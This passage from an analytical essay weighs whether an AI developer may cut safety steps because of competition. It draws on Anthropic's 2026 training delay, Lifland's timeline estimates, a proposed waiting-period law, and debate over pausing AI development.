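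In February Anthropic said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. By November it was holding itself back although no competitor had agreed to do the same. These positions are consistent, because a company that hasn't promised to pause can still choose to, depending on the circumstances. But Anthropic's restraint counts against a developer's claim that competition leaves it no choice.

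Even by the developer's own standard, a delay might be better than cutting safety steps, and it would break no rule. In the worked example, suppose a delay lowers the careful developer's chance of being first from 40% to 38%. If the extra work lowers the risk of its own system from 5% to about 4.2%, the total risk stays at 14%, and any greater reduction would lower the total. If the developer lost more of its lead, it would need a larger improvement in safety to keep the total from rising.

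How much the delay slows AI development is disputed. Lifland's model suggests that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. One reason the estimate is so small is that Anthropic's other research continues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale work will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. These moves may matter more than the six-week delay.

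Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Lifland thinks this rule would matter more than the delay if the company followed it throughout a period of rapid progress. He estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects such a law to postpone the two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they illustrate why a rule for every leading company is a serious alternative to an exception for one.

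Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin. The author does believe that the company moved something. In a filing of 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk. The filing listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

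The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei published his essay eleven days later, and the price rose about 7% that morning. But a major stock index added the company that day, so funds tracking it had to buy the shares, and Tech Trenches concedes that nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. A company can delay a model because it is worried and also profit from telling people so, and public documents won't show which motive was stronger. On Hooker's theory the motive doesn't settle whether the delay was right, but it would matter to anyone deciding whether to believe the company the next time it said it had no alternative.

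### Whether restraint spreads to rivals

Amodei's race to the top is supposed to work partly through recruitment. He says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few candidates do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field, but he thinks it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. So a developer that relied on this method wouldn't need to break its safety rules to stay ahead.

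thezvi calls this a cool dynamic but worries that it could mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention its responsible practices, so the other companies may get an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter to recruits. He adds that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards very powerful AI as well as to be more careful.

Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators seems to have influenced OpenAI, which quickly followed. The essays published on 30 November are weaker evidence of such influence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI should surpass people, with safeguards required before each step. They had presumably written most of their essay already. In neither case can anyone observe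 what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had kept quiet.

The same problem affects the argument for dropping the pledge to pause. Anthropic fears that if it paused under a binding promise, less careful companies would set the pace. Its delay in late 2026 can't test this, because the delay was short, much of the company's research continued, and OpenAI had pauses of its own. A competitor that later speeds up might have planned to do so anyway. Even a year of records wouldn't show whether a credible promise would have slowed other companies, as some race models predict.

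### Rules for everyone

Both companies now say they want rules that also bind their competitors. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep cautious labs from being disadvantaged, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Amodei proposes a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and limits on the pace of development. He presents it as the second part of his September call for a slowdown, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Anthropic had also planned to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports.

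A developer can't claim that these methods have failed while it is still drafting them. It could claim that they will be too slow, since a law may take years and a rival may need only months. That would be a proper argument under Hooker's clause, but the developer would have to name a particular rival and date, and explain why a pause, a warning to the authorities or an emergency order wouldn't work in the meantime.

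Amodei rejects the alternative of stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", for the reasons he gives for building AI at all and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If the main rival is a foreign government, his fear of authoritarian control is the most serious reason to think permissible methods won't be enough.

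Lifland would take the steps in a different order. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This is close to what the prevent-disaster clause requires, since he would take the dangerous course only as a last resort and only as far as necessary. Amodei would answer that the pause might give away the lead. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but that is far short of an agreement to slow down.

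thezvi doubts that the danger from China explains Amodei's whole position, since Amodei also mentions the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be safe. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. If Amodei said yes, competition would be what stands in the way of a pause, and an agreement with the competitors would be the alternative to pursue before breaking any safety rule. If he said no, Anthropic would want to keep building even without a reckless rival, and it couldn't then give the rival as its reason for continuing.
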